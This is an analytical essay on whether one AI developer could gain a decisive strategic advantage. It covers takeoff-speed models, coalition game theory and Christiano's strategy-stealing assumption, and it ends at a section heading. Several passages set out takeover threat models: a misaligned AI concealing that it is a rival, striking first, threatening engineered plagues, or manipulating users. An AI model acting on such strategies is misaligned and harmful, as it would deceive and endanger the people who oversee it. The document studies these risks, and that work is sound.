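Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepts Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still gives at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He points out that the best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and that one ship of a new type could sometimes defeat a whole fleet of old ones. A leader would therefore only need to get far enough ahead in time, which he thinks it could do without out-inventing everyone else.

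In his model, each project can use its own discoveries and everything that others publish. Suppose ten rivals each make 10 discoveries a month and publish them all, while the leader makes 12 and publishes none. The leader can then use all 112 discoveries, but each rival can use only the 100 that the rivals made.

Rivals could catch up by learning the leader's secrets. Kokotajlo expects secrets to spread at about today's pace even if research becomes 100 times faster, because leaks and spying depend on people and institutions. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial machines secret, but Kokotajlo thinks secrets leak far more from an entire economy than from an AI project.

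He imagines the leading companies going quiet and living on investors' money. In this scenario, a one-year lead shrinks to six months, which he compares to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months would correspond to only 5 to 50 years, so reaching 150 years would require faster progress than he assumed.

Kokotajlo also considers whether the other developers could unite and withhold their discoveries from the leader. He thinks this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. That obstacle would matter less once AI systems did the research and could exchange complete records of their work. He adds that a successful coalition would be a single project with a decisive advantage.

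#### Why the argument needs automation

Kokotajlo later withdrew part of this argument because, as *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains, a lead in secrets lasts for less time when general progress is faster. If progress speeds up tenfold, the same stock of secrets keeps the leader ahead for only a tenth as long.

If AI research becomes ten times faster, the leader has to build up secrets ten times as fast to keep the same lead in months. It can't do that if 90% of the ideas it uses come from public research, because its competitors benefit from faster public research too. Kokotajlo guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be in a position to gain a decisive advantage.

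Few companies could reach that share with human staff, but a company that automated its research before anyone else might. So the strongest version of Kokotajlo's argument is about one developer's research speeding up while the others' doesn't, rather than about gradual progress.

### Would followers' AI speed up copying too?

Suppose human engineers need a year to work out how a new product was made and build their own. If the leader's research runs 100 times faster than today's, the leader makes 100 years of progress at today's pace during that year. A follower whose AI makes copying ten times faster needs about five weeks and falls ten years behind, measured at today's pace. If the follower's AI makes copying 100 times faster, it needs less than four days and falls only one year behind.

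Davidson argues that copying should speed up at least as much as discovery, since the copier starts with clues such as a finished product or a public demonstration. As with countries, this depends on the followers having AI nearly as good as the leader's. He estimates that in a very fast acceleration, a six-month lead might mean a millionfold difference in effective compute. He compares this to having 1,000 times as many researchers, all much smarter and thinking four times as fast, and agrees that copying could then be too slow to help.

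Automation also removes some of the usual ways rivals learn a leader's secrets. Once AI systems make the discoveries, few people may know the important secrets, so rivals would have few people to hire or bribe. Kokotajlo expects hacking to become harder too if the leader's AI runs its security. Davidson thinks products and announcements have spread more knowledge than spies, so less spying might not matter much.

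The followers' best chance may be to rent the leader's AI. If the two leading developers are closely matched, both have a commercial reason to sell access, and a customer can use that access to study other companies' products. A developer with no close rival can refuse to sell access, or sell only its second-best system. Copying can therefore help a coalition keep up when the followers are already close, but it is least reliable when they are far behind and need it most.

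### What r measures

Suppose AI systems do all of a developer's research on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets those chips do more research, which produces better software. But discoveries become harder to make as the easy ones run out. Which effect is stronger depends on the *returns to research* (*r*), the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

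If *r* is 1, each doubling of software takes the same time as the one before. The required research doubles each time, but so does the speed at which the AI systems do it. If *r* is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster without new chips. If it is below 1, they slow down. In the previous section's growth equation, *p* equals 2 − 1/*r*, so a head start grows in relative terms exactly when *r* is above 1.

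| *r* | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 1,500 years |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 4.5 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 89% as long | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 71% as long | 3.3 months |
| 3.6 | 61% as long | 2.5 months |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. The figure of one month for the first doubling is also an assumption. If training methods improve threefold a year, as earlier estimates suggest, efficiency now doubles about every eight months, so doubling it in one month would require research to go about eight times faster.

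Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the evidence makes an *r* above 1 quite plausible. Some of the best data come from computer vision, where Epoch AI's researchers estimated *r* at about 1.4. That figure needs adjusting for automated research on language models. It should be raised because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper to run, and lowered because past researchers also had more and more chips to experiment with and may have found the easiest improvements first.

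In a follow-up, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden use a central estimate of 1.2 for *r* and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, it has a 58% chance of being above 1. These estimates settle little, because the gains in the table run from almost nothing at one end of the range to a thousandfold within a season at the other.

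Hanson's 2008 criticism of Yudkowsky also applies here. He compared such models to business plans in which sales suddenly shoot up, and pointed out that explosive growth is easy to write into an equation but much rarer in practice. The estimates of *r* do rest on real data, but those data cover human research in particular fields over a limited period, and nobody has measured *r* over ten further doublings.

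### Do researchers or experiments set the pace?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If the number of chips is fixed, a thousand times as many automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. How much this slows them down depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, output hits a ceiling no matter how many researchers a developer adds, but at 1 or above, output can keep growing.

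The table takes a standard economic formula in which labour and compute start out equally important, then adds labour while holding compute fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research speed with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 5 times | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 32 times | None |
| 2.6 | 330 times | None |

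Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their analysis puts it at about 2.6, which implies that experiments would hardly slow automated research. Another puts it at about zero, which implies that extra researchers would be useless without extra chips.

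The two versions measure compute differently. The 2.6 estimate uses all the operations available for research. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and developers responded by using far more of it per researcher, as they would if compute could replace researchers.

The estimate near zero is based on how many experiments a developer could run at close to the size of its best model. Those models grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments stayed expensive, and developers couldn't run vastly more of them per researcher. The disagreement therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in large models. Ten years of data from four companies can't settle that, especially since automation would push the ratio of researchers to chips far beyond the range observed.

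Eth and Davidson think limited compute probably wouldn't stop AI progress from accelerating. Better researchers could choose more informative experiments, cancel bad ones early and learn more from small models. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments on models of a given ability. These are good reasons to expect compute to be less of a bottleneck than today's practice suggests, but they are much weaker if important discoveries only show up at the largest scale.

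A strong compute bottleneck would help a coalition. Suppose the leader has 40 units of compute, three followers have 60 together, and the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers is 0.5. Unlimited automated researchers would raise the leader's research output from 40 to 80. The followers, if they pooled everything, would produce 60 before automating and 120 after. With an elasticity well above 1, a leader that automated first could produce many times more than the followers.

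### How delay and shared discoveries change the feedback

The calculation with *r* assumes that AI does all the research and that each improvement takes effect at once. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, relaxes both assumptions. His test for whether progress feeds on itself is

R = *χa*/*σ*.

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could raise research productivity, *χ* is the share of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds. If R is below 1, the improvements shrink with each round, although AI can still speed up research a good deal.

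R equals *r* when research effort rises in full proportion to software efficiency. If human review, failed tests or other obstacles waste part of the gain, R is lower. With *r* at 1.2, the process sustains itself only if more than 83% of the gain survives these obstacles. A developer could therefore have favourable returns to research but no runaway progress, because too little of what its AI produces ends up in the next model.

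Burtsev also shows that there is a limit to how much adding researchers or chips can speed up the feedback. In 2008 Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to a nuclear reactor, whose output can double in a tenth of a second even when each neutron leads to only 1.0006 more. The reactor can do this because each round of its chain reaction is extremely short, whereas a round of AI development can take months. If R is 1.5 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, a small lead can't double in less than about ten months. This limit would be much looser for developers that can upgrade their AI researchers without a long new training run.

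Developers in a coalition can speed each other up by learning from one another. Suppose each of three followers has an internal R of 0.7, so its own improvements would fade. If each also gains 0.2 from each of the other two, their combined R is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1, and progress across the group feeds on itself. This is close to Hanson's picture, in which the economy accelerates even though no project could accelerate alone.

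Burtsev compares three illustrative worlds. With closed laboratories, getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 6.1 years, and the gap between developers gradually widens. With open exchange it takes 2.8 years, even though everyone puts in 20% less effort. With competing national blocs it takes about 4.5 years. He chose the numbers to show how the mechanisms differ, not to forecast dates, and no one has yet measured how much real developers contribute to each other's research in this sense. Still, the model gives followers a reason to share discoveries early, since companies that each fall short of R = 1 might exceed it together.

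### What has automation done so far?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work. OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities.

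These are large changes in half a year, but Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. The two findings are compatible, because if AI finished a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only about a third faster. AI may speed up the rest too, but people and experiments can still limit the pace.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues concluded that the feedback wasn't yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which fits Anthropic's finding. But Burtsev, whose condition for such acceleration closely resembles theirs, warns that a process just past the threshold would at first look like ordinary fast progress, so the lack of a visible jump is weaker evidence than it seems that the threshold hasn't been crossed. It is more useful to track whether each new model speeds up the research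 behind the next one by more than the last model did. Outsiders can't easily check this, since most of the relevant data are inside the companies.

### How long a lead would matter?

Davidson and Houlden estimate that, once AI can fully automate AI research, there is a 60% chance that a software-driven acceleration would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same period. A developer six months behind would trail by 18 months' worth of progress at today's pace if three years of progress took twelve months, and by five years' worth if ten years of progress did.

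Burtsev's scenarios show a similar range. In one with moderately strong feedback, getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 2.7 years, so a follower six months behind still reaches human-level AI long before the leader reaches superintelligence. In his fastest scenario it takes about five months, so the same follower reaches human-level AI only after the leader has superintelligence.

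The next table compares the two developers' software efficiency when the leader has completed ten doublings. The assumptions are *r* = 1.2, a first doubling of one month, equal numbers of chips, and no copying or delays.

| The follower automates its research | Leader's software, compared with the follower's |
|---|---|
| 1 week after the leader | 1.6 times as efficient |
| 2 weeks after | 2.4 times |
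| 6 weeks after | 10 times |
| 4 months after | 180 times |
| 6 months after | 850 times |

A follower that automates AI research within two weeks of the leader stays in roughly the same position as followers today. Its system is somewhat worse, but good enough to help it copy the leader and understand what the leader is doing. Most current lags are four to eight months, which would leave the follower hundreds of times less efficient than the leader. OpenAI and Anthropic were much closer than that on public tests in June 2026, so the most plausible way for a balance to survive is for two or three developers to automate at almost the same time.

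They would also need similar amounts of compute. In the example where the leader has 40 units and three followers have 20 each, a follower working alone has half the leader's chips. If research speed is proportional to chips, the leader's software ends up about 80 times as efficient as the follower's, even if both automate on the same day. If doubling the chips raises research speed by only 41%, because researchers working in parallel duplicate effort, the leader's software still ends up about 19 times as efficient. The gap between real developers may be smaller, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar amounts of compute at the end of 2025.

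The result changes if the followers pool all 60 of their units in one research effort. They then need 4.2 months for ten doublings, while the leader needs 6.3. They could start two months late and still reach ten doublings at the same time as the leader, or about five weeks late if extra chips bring the smaller gain in speed. But they would have to share chips and discoveries from the day they started. They also may not know when the leader started, because a company can automate its research without releasing anything.

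## Does holding most of the resources secure most of the influence?

Suppose the followers keep pace, act together and still have 60 units of compute to the leader's 40. In a contest where everyone has the same options, this majority can guarantee itself only half of what is at stake, while a majority of 99 to 1 can guarantee itself 99%. Real contests are less symmetrical, and the differences tend to favour whoever can hide, has less to lose or strikes first.

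### A contest between identical players

In 2017 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor defined a *symmetric unit-sum game*. Each of *n* players chooses an action. The rules divide a prize among the players based on their actions and on some fact about the world that the players might not know in advance. No share can be negative, and the shares add up to 1, so one player can gain only if others lose. The game is symmetric in the sense that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares.

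A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions jointly. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose them, which may involve chance. Taylor proved that a large enough coalition can always expect a certain share of the prize, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. With 99 players against one, the proof works like this:

1. The 99 find out what policy their opponent is using.
2. They split into 99 groups of one, and each group follows that policy independently.
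3. The game now has 100 groups of the same size doing the same thing, so by symmetry they all expect the same share.
4. The shares add up to 1, so the opponent can't expect more than 1/100, and the coalition gets the rest.

More generally, a coalition with at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players can form *k* − 1 groups as large as its opponent, which makes *k* matching groups including the opponent. The opponent can expect at most 1/*k*, so the coalition can expect at least (*k* − 1)/*k*. Any players left over can do as they like, because their shares can't be negative and belong to the coalition.

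If we count each unit of compute as one player, the coalition's guarantee depends on how many whole groups of the leader's size it can form. With *q* such groups, it can expect at least *q*/(*q* + 1) of the influence.

| Coalition against leader | Coalition's share of resources | Share it can be sure of |
|---|---|---|
| 99 against 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 80 against 20 | 80% | 80% |
| 72 against 28 (the other four large developers against OpenAI) | 72% | 67% |
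| 60 against 40 (the running example) | 60% | 50% |
| 45 against 55 | 45% | None |

In the running example, the coalition can form one group of 40, and the remaining 20 units add nothing to the guarantee.

The groups don't have to coordinate with one another, which helps a coalition of separate owners. But each group has to be as united internally as the opponent. Against the 40-unit leader, two followers would have to act as a single group, which is difficult because they would have to share compute and secrets.

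#### Why a minority has no guarantee

Taylor also proved that, in some symmetric games, any majority can take almost everything. Suppose 100 players each name a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who name the most popular number split the prize. If a coalition of 60 picks a number at random and all its members name it, that number always wins. Each of the 40 outsiders has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing it, and would still have to split the prize with the coalition, so together the outsiders expect less than 0.1% of the prize.

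The outsiders cannot improve this, even though they make up 40% of the players. So a game's symmetry does not guarantee a 40% minority even 1%. A leader with 40 units has no such guarantee against a united coalition, and neither do followers once the leader has more than half the units.

The 60 win so much only because they keep the number they name secret. If a spy told the outsiders, they would name it too and get 40% of the prize. A small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, since a large group has more members who might talk. The copying strategy doesn't require a secret shared by the whole coalition, so it is more robust, although it offers less.

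### How two players can beat three

A majority can lose even in a symmetric game. In the following five-player game, three players can lose to two. Each player chooses red or blue. Those who chose the less popular colour win, and each of the others pays 1, which the winners split equally.

Two of the players agree that one will choose red and the other blue. The remaining three can then all choose the same colour or split two to one.

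| How the three choose | Total result for the two | Total result for the three |
|---|---|---|
| All the same colour | 4 − 1 = +3 | −3 |
| Two of one colour, one of the other | 1.5 − 1 = +0.5 | −0.5 |

The three lose overall whether they choose the same colour or split, even if they see the other two players' choices first. If all three choose the same colour, one of the other two wins alone and collects 4, and the other pays 1. If the three split, one of them wins and two lose, while one of the other two wins and one loses.

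This game has the same proportions as the running example if each player stands for 20 units of compute. The leader is the pair, because a single owner can easily coordinate two choices, and the followers are the other three players.

Taylor's guarantee still holds. If everyone puts in 1 at the start, the game has a fixed prize of 5. If the three followers all choose the same colour, they get nothing. If two of them copy the leader by choosing different colours, the three get 2.5 between them, which is exactly half the prize and the most they can get.

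After splitting their choices, two of the followers can also abandon the third by sharing gains and losses only with each other. The two then gain 0.5 in total, as does the leader, while the third follower loses 1. As in the bargaining over a prize of 100, the coalition is vulnerable because some members can do without another.

The colour game is artificial because it penalises players for being in a crowd, and few contests between AI developers would work that way. But it does show that, besides equal options and good information, a majority needs to be able to split into groups the same size as its opponent. With 80 units against 40, for example, the coalition could form two groups of 40 and break even.

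### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers what would have to be true for Taylor's result to apply to people and AI systems. He imagines that misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control the other 99%, and hopes that humans will then decide what happens to at least 99% of the universe.

Whether holding most of the resources secures most of the influence depends on what Paul Christiano calls the *strategy-stealing assumption*. It says that for every strategy a misaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a comparable one that gains about as much *flexible* influence. Influence is flexible if its holder can decide later what to do with it. An AI that only wants paperclips can start turning a mine into paperclips today. People don't yet know what they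 want in the long run, so they need to keep the mine, or something they could trade for it.

Christiano finds the assumption plausible because most ways of gathering resources work for anyone. An aligned AI can make the same investments as a misaligned one and put the returns in a different bank account. Some strategies are available only to groups of a certain size, such as favouring trading partners who share one's values, which works better the more of them there are. A majority can copy a minority that does this, but a minority is too small to copy a majority.

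#### A comparable strategy has to exist, but nobody has to imitate

The name comes from an argument about two-player games in which both players have the same moves and an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a sure way to win. The first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Both players would then be sure to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a sure way to win. The first player in this argument steals a hypothetical strategy rather than copying a real opponent.

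Christiano means something similar. He expects an aligned AI to find good plans by the same methods a misaligned AI uses, not to watch the misaligned AI and copy its actions. Copying would often be a terrible plan because some strategies, such as shooting first in a duel, work only for the side that uses them first.

To meet this assumption, followers need more than a 60-to-40 lead in total resources. They also have to be close to the leader in capability, because Taylor's players all choose from the same list of actions. If the leader's AI can think of plans that no follower's AI would think of, the followers have a shorter list. Extra chips would help only if more attempts would eventually find the missing plans.

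*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* illustrates strategy stealing with a hedge fund that has $1 million and accidentally gives $100,000 to a competitor. The fund can divide its remaining $900,000 into nine smaller funds that each invest as the competitor does, and so expect to keep 90% of their combined money. This fails if the competitor hides its trades, or if it relies on a machine-learning model and the fund has no engineers who could build one.

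More detailed knowledge can make up for missing skill. If the fund had the competitor's code and data, it could run the same model without understanding it, much as a follower could run a stolen AI model.

### What could make it fail?

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could be false. When commenting on the essay, Lukas Finnveden grouped many of them by cause, and the grouping below is close to his.

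#### Some goals are easier to pursue

Christiano thinks the most important failure is a failure of AI alignment. If developers can build very capable AI but can't align it, building it helps only those whose goals happen to match the AI's. If one of the three followers loses control of its AI systems in this way, the coalition still nominally has 60 units but no longer controls a majority.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questions the 99-to-1 starting point for a related reason. He worries most about scenarios in which developers fail to solve alignment and deploy their systems anyway, and he expects misaligned AI to get most of the resources in those scenarios. In a reply to a comment, Christiano adds that people might also hand resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

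Institutions raise a similar problem. It may be easier to build a company or bureaucracy that pursues something measurable, such as this quarter's sales, than one that pursues what people care about more deeply. Christiano worries less about this because institutions still depend on the people who run them.

Goals also affect how easily agents can join forces. Several AI systems whose goals are simple to write down could agree on an explicit compromise and pursue it together. People would have to set up a joint venture and then work out how to govern whatever it produced. Misaligned AI with 1% of the resources might therefore run one very efficient coalition, while humans with the other 99% couldn't form 99 coalitions that worked as well.

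Christiano doesn't expect this to be a large problem, because people who want flexible influence already have reasonable ways to share it. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who disagreed with several of Christiano's points in the comments, thinks coordination could remain hard even in the long run.

How much a coalition loses by failing to merge depends on whether growth speeds up with size. If it does, the copying argument can still work, because each group is as large as the opponent and grows just as fast. In the earlier growth example with *p* = 2, if two followers merge and the third stays alone, the merged pair keeps level with the leader. By year 9, the leader and the pair have 400 units each and the third follower has 36. The coalition's share has fallen from 60% to 52% and is approaching the half that Taylor's result guarantees. If all three stay separate, their combined share falls to 21%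 by then.

#### People want other things too

A misaligned AI might put all its resources into gaining influence over the future, while people also want to enjoy their lives now. In Christiano's example, humans have 99% of the resources but spend only a tenth of them on long-term influence, so the AI ends up with roughly 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He regards this as a one-time loss and thinks a majority could recover some of it, for instance by taxing those who save.

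The loss is one-time only if people's other spending doesn't slow their growth. Otherwise their share keeps shrinking, even if they start with 99 units and the AI with 1. If the AI reinvests everything and doubles its resources each year, while people consume half of what they could reinvest and grow by 50%, the AI has 15% of the total after ten years and 76% after twenty. But if people consume only 1%, the AI's resources take about 140 years to double relative to theirs. Once an economy is very rich, 1% of it might support everyone in comfort, so people needn't lose their influence this way if they are willing to save.

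People also object to some methods of growth. Dai suggests that the fastest way to gain resources might involve creating large numbers of suffering digital minds, and that a misaligned AI might choose such a method so that nobody else would copy it. Christiano isn't sure that is possible. In a 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Joe Carlsmith discusses the more general worry that good values have built-in disadvantages in competition. If they do, solving alignment wouldn't be enough, because people whose AI systems served them perfectly could still lose to someone who cared only about growth.

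Two items on the list, value drift and the possibility that our civilisation is running inside a simulation, have little to do with competition between rivals. Values change from one generation to the next, so a 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no reliable way to make later people honour them. Christiano considers this the clearest historical failure of the assumption, but it worries him less, partly because he is happy for later generations to make up their own minds. He thinks being in a simulation could change which strategies are best but wouldn't obviously break the assumption.

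#### People are easier to harm and to persuade

An AI that only cares about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague or ruin the ecosystems that people depend on. People can't make the same threat, but they could threaten its chips and power stations, since machines rely on complicated infrastructure too. Christiano accepts that machines might be more fragile than people.

Aligned AI has an extra weakness because it needs living people to tell it what they want. As a last resort, it could put some of them into cold storage and revive them later. Christiano thinks this would work, but he almost certainly doesn't expect it to be necessary and knows most people would hate it.

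An attacker can also change people's minds instead of killing them. If an aligned AI does whatever its user wants, anyone who can manipulate the user can redirect the AI. The user could avoid this by talking to almost nobody, but few people would accept living that way.

A simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, might be easier to spread than a subtle one. Someone with an easily spread ideology can then gain more influence through persuasion than others can. Christiano thinks this matters more than direct manipulation of users, because it could begin before AI is very powerful.

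#### The prize can shrink

Taylor's result requires a fixed prize. Christiano thinks the prize is roughly fixed in the long run, since nearly all the universe's resources are far from Earth and a delay of a few decades in reaching them hardly matters. But a war could destroy much of what both sides want, and the possibility of one changes how they bargain. In his example, 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another. The 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the 99% have no similar threat to make. He has no firm view about how serious this problem is.

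In a small game, a developer willing to risk disaster can beat an equally strong rival. Developer A values its own victory at 3, a victory by developer B at 2, and a disaster in which both lose at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and the other two outcomes at 0.

A moves first and can surrender, pass or gamble. Whoever gambles has a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of causing the disaster. If A passes, B has the same three options. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

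B would gamble if it got the chance, because gambling is worth 1.8 to it (60% of 3) and passing is worth only 1.5. A's options are therefore worth the following:

| A's choice | What happens | Value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 60% chance that A wins | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass | B gambles, with a 60% chance of winning | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2 |

A surrenders because it cares what happens if it loses, even though it had the same options as B and moved first. If A had valued B's victory at less than 1.8, it would have gambled instead. So a coalition is most likely to give in to a reckless rival whose victory would be tolerable, such as a company that would run the world badly but keep people alive. If the rival is an AI that would leave people with nothing, the coalition has little reason to surrender, and the danger is that both sides gamble.

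An actor that doesn't mind extinction can also gain an advantage without trying to cause it, by using productive technologies that careful actors avoid. Christiano doesn't think this matters much, since causing extinction on purpose is much easier than causing it by accident. Dai points out that some people might want to cause extinction on purpose, and Christiano agrees that they would have an advantage too. Finnveden adds that a small group has less reason to contribute to common safety but benefits from it as much as anyone. In a coalition, each follower could leave precautions to the others.

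#### How seriously should we take the list?

Despite all this, Christiano concludes that the assumption, though not strictly true, is close enough that we can mostly act as if it were. In a poll on the essay's page, 23 people gave their probability that this conclusion is right. The median answer was 28%, and only four people answered above 50%. The respondents chose to take part and were probably a small fraction of the essay's readers, so the poll is only evidence that the conclusion is disputed.

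Part of the disagreement may be about how to use the assumption. It looks weak as a prediction that people will keep 99% of the influence, because several of the failures seem likely and most of them hurt the same side. It works better as a checklist. Someone who thinks a coalition's majority will protect people can go through the eleven failures and explain why each one won't happen or would do little damage.

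### Can an AI that defers to its user keep up?

Dai's main objection is that keeping an AI under human control is in tension with keeping it competitive. If an AI is aligned in the sense of respecting its user's decisions, it has to go along with the user's mistakes. It will then do worse than an AI that pursues its own long-term goal with superhuman planning, and a rival can exploit the errors. If it overrides the user's mistakes instead, the user is no longer in charge.

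Christiano replies that an AI can defer to its user without following the user's tactical ideas. An instruction such as "start a car company" would limit the AI to the user's own business sense, but the user could instead ask it to make money while keeping the user in control of the company. Better still, the user could ask it to gain flexible influence for later use. Even if the AI knew nothing else about its user, it could look for strategies useful for many different long-term goals, and he doesn't see why that should work worse than a rival's planning.

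Dai responds by imagining a chess game against a superhuman AI. He can see that his opponent keeps getting better positions, but this doesn't help him choose a move. He can compete only by handing every decision to an AI of his own that plays directly to win, whatever he thinks of its moves.

He also suspects Christiano of using "short-term preferences" in two senses. In arguments about safety, the term seems to mean narrow wishes that a person can easily check, such as scheduling a meeting for Tuesday, but in arguments about competition it seems to cover goals as broad as gaining influence. Christiano responds that his training method uses the narrow preferences, while the AI that people eventually use would act on what they would want after reflection and would learn how to value resources from an even smarter AI.

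This reply answers the claim that a deferential AI must plan badly. It also means that people would have to trust plans they couldn't evaluate, so the approach would depend on whether the AI really was trying to help them. Christiano accepts this and calls it the main way the approach is likely to fail. Dai's objection therefore leads back to alignment, the first item on the list.

It also bears on how a coalition would fare before anyone had fully solved that problem. Followers who didn't trust their AI systems would want people to review important decisions. If a review takes a day and the leader's AI acts within seconds, the coalition could lose a contest it had the resources to win. A single delay sets the coalition back by a fixed amount of time, but reviewing every decision permanently slows its growth, as people's consumption did in the example above.

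### What the theorem's symmetry leaves out

The players in Taylor's game all know that they are in a game. They choose at the same moment, and none of them can remove another before the prize is divided. But a misaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources would have good reason to hide that it was a rival. If it did, whoever held the other 99% couldn't match its strategy, because they wouldn't know they had a rival.

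If a rival with 1% of the resources could disable everyone else in one surprise attack, the majority's 99% would make no difference. The majority could in principle have destroyed its rival with overwhelming force at any time, but it had no target until the attack had already happened. Whether such an attack would succeed depends on how attack compares with defence, which we can't determine from symmetry.

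How far a real contest departs from symmetry depends partly on who the leader is.

| What differs | If the leader is a company or government | If the leader is a misaligned AI acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | It can hide unreleased models, but hardly its data centres | It may hide that it has any plans of its own |
| Vulnerability | Its people need food, clean air and safety, as the followers' people do | It needs chips and electricity, but not a habitable planet |
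| Willingness to destroy | Usually low, since it wants to survive and to have something to rule | Unknown, and possibly high |
| Moving first | It may automate its research before anyone notices | It can wait until an attack is likely to work |

A misaligned AI has the advantage in most rows of the table, so a coalition with a given majority of the resources should be safer against a company or government than against such an AI. An AI that still runs only in its developer's data centres is an exception, because it depends on power and chips that people control, and they could switch it off if they understood the danger.

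Christiano points out that a large coalition can also stop a minority from carrying out its strategy instead of matching it, though the theorem doesn't require this. With 99% of the resources, the coalition could ban a dangerous technology or shut down the systems that use it. With 60%, it would have to act early, while the minority still depended on chips, power or customers that the coalition could take away.

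## If the coalition keeps pace, are people safer?

Three equally strong AI developers could be slightly safer for people than a single leader, or far more dangerous. In a worked example below, the chance of disaster is 19% with a single leader and 14% to 55% with three equal developers, depending mainly on whether their AI systems go wrong together and whether two developers can contain the third.

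### Would the coalition's own AI systems be aligned?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, imagine that each new AI system has a 10% chance of being aligned. If one system defeats all the others, people have a 10% chance of living under an aligned one. If many systems survive, about 10% of them will be aligned. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the second outcome, because people would then have some powerful advocates. Even if most systems were misaligned, people might keep some influence by joining alliances, as small states do.

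This relies on the law of large numbers, which requires the systems' chances of being aligned to be at least partly independent. If ten systems each have a fully independent 10% chance of being aligned, the probability that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If the same training flaw affects all ten, so that either all are aligned or none are, the probability is only 10%. The expected share of aligned systems is 10% in both cases.

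| Chance that each system is aligned | At least one of ten, if independent | At least six of ten, if independent | All ten, if they share one fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 0.015% | 10% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 38% | 50% |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 99.8% | 90% |

Independence helps a great deal if one aligned system is enough to protect people, for example by warning them about the others. But if protection requires an aligned majority, independence makes people less safe when alignment is unlikely. If each system has a 10% chance of being aligned, ten independent systems have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of an aligned majority, compared with 1 in 10 for ten systems that are either all aligned or all misaligned. The theorem in the previous section implies that an aligned minority has no guaranteed share of the influence. So independent systems are a good substitute for reliable alignment only if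 a few aligned ones can protect people.

#### Why the systems might fail alike

Competitors often settle on similar designs. Most fighter planes in the First World War were biplanes and most in the Second were metal monoplanes, whichever country built them. Leading AI developers nearly all use the transformer, train on much of the same text and refine their models in similar ways. If these methods produce a misaligned system at one company, they will probably do so at the others. The Manhattan Project developed two very different bombs at once, and both worked, but in that case a single wealthy government chose to fund both designs in case one failed.

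Copying makes the systems even more similar, because followers may pick up the leader's flaws along with its skills. A coalition that keeps pace by copying could therefore be a poor safeguard against those flaws.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even if they had different designs and came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

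These are mistakes on tests, and two models can share a misconception about chemistry without sharing a goal. The results make full independence hard to believe, but they don't show where between 10% and 65% the true probability of having at least one aligned system lies. If there were a 50% chance that the ten systems were all aligned or all misaligned together, and a 50% chance that they were independent, that probability would be 38%.

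Systems can also be misaligned for the same reason and still have different goals. If training tends to produce simple substitutes for the goals developers intended, separately trained systems could end up with much the same goal. If it produces more or less random goals, the systems will be rivals, and people might be able to play them off against each other.

### Would the systems check one another or collude?

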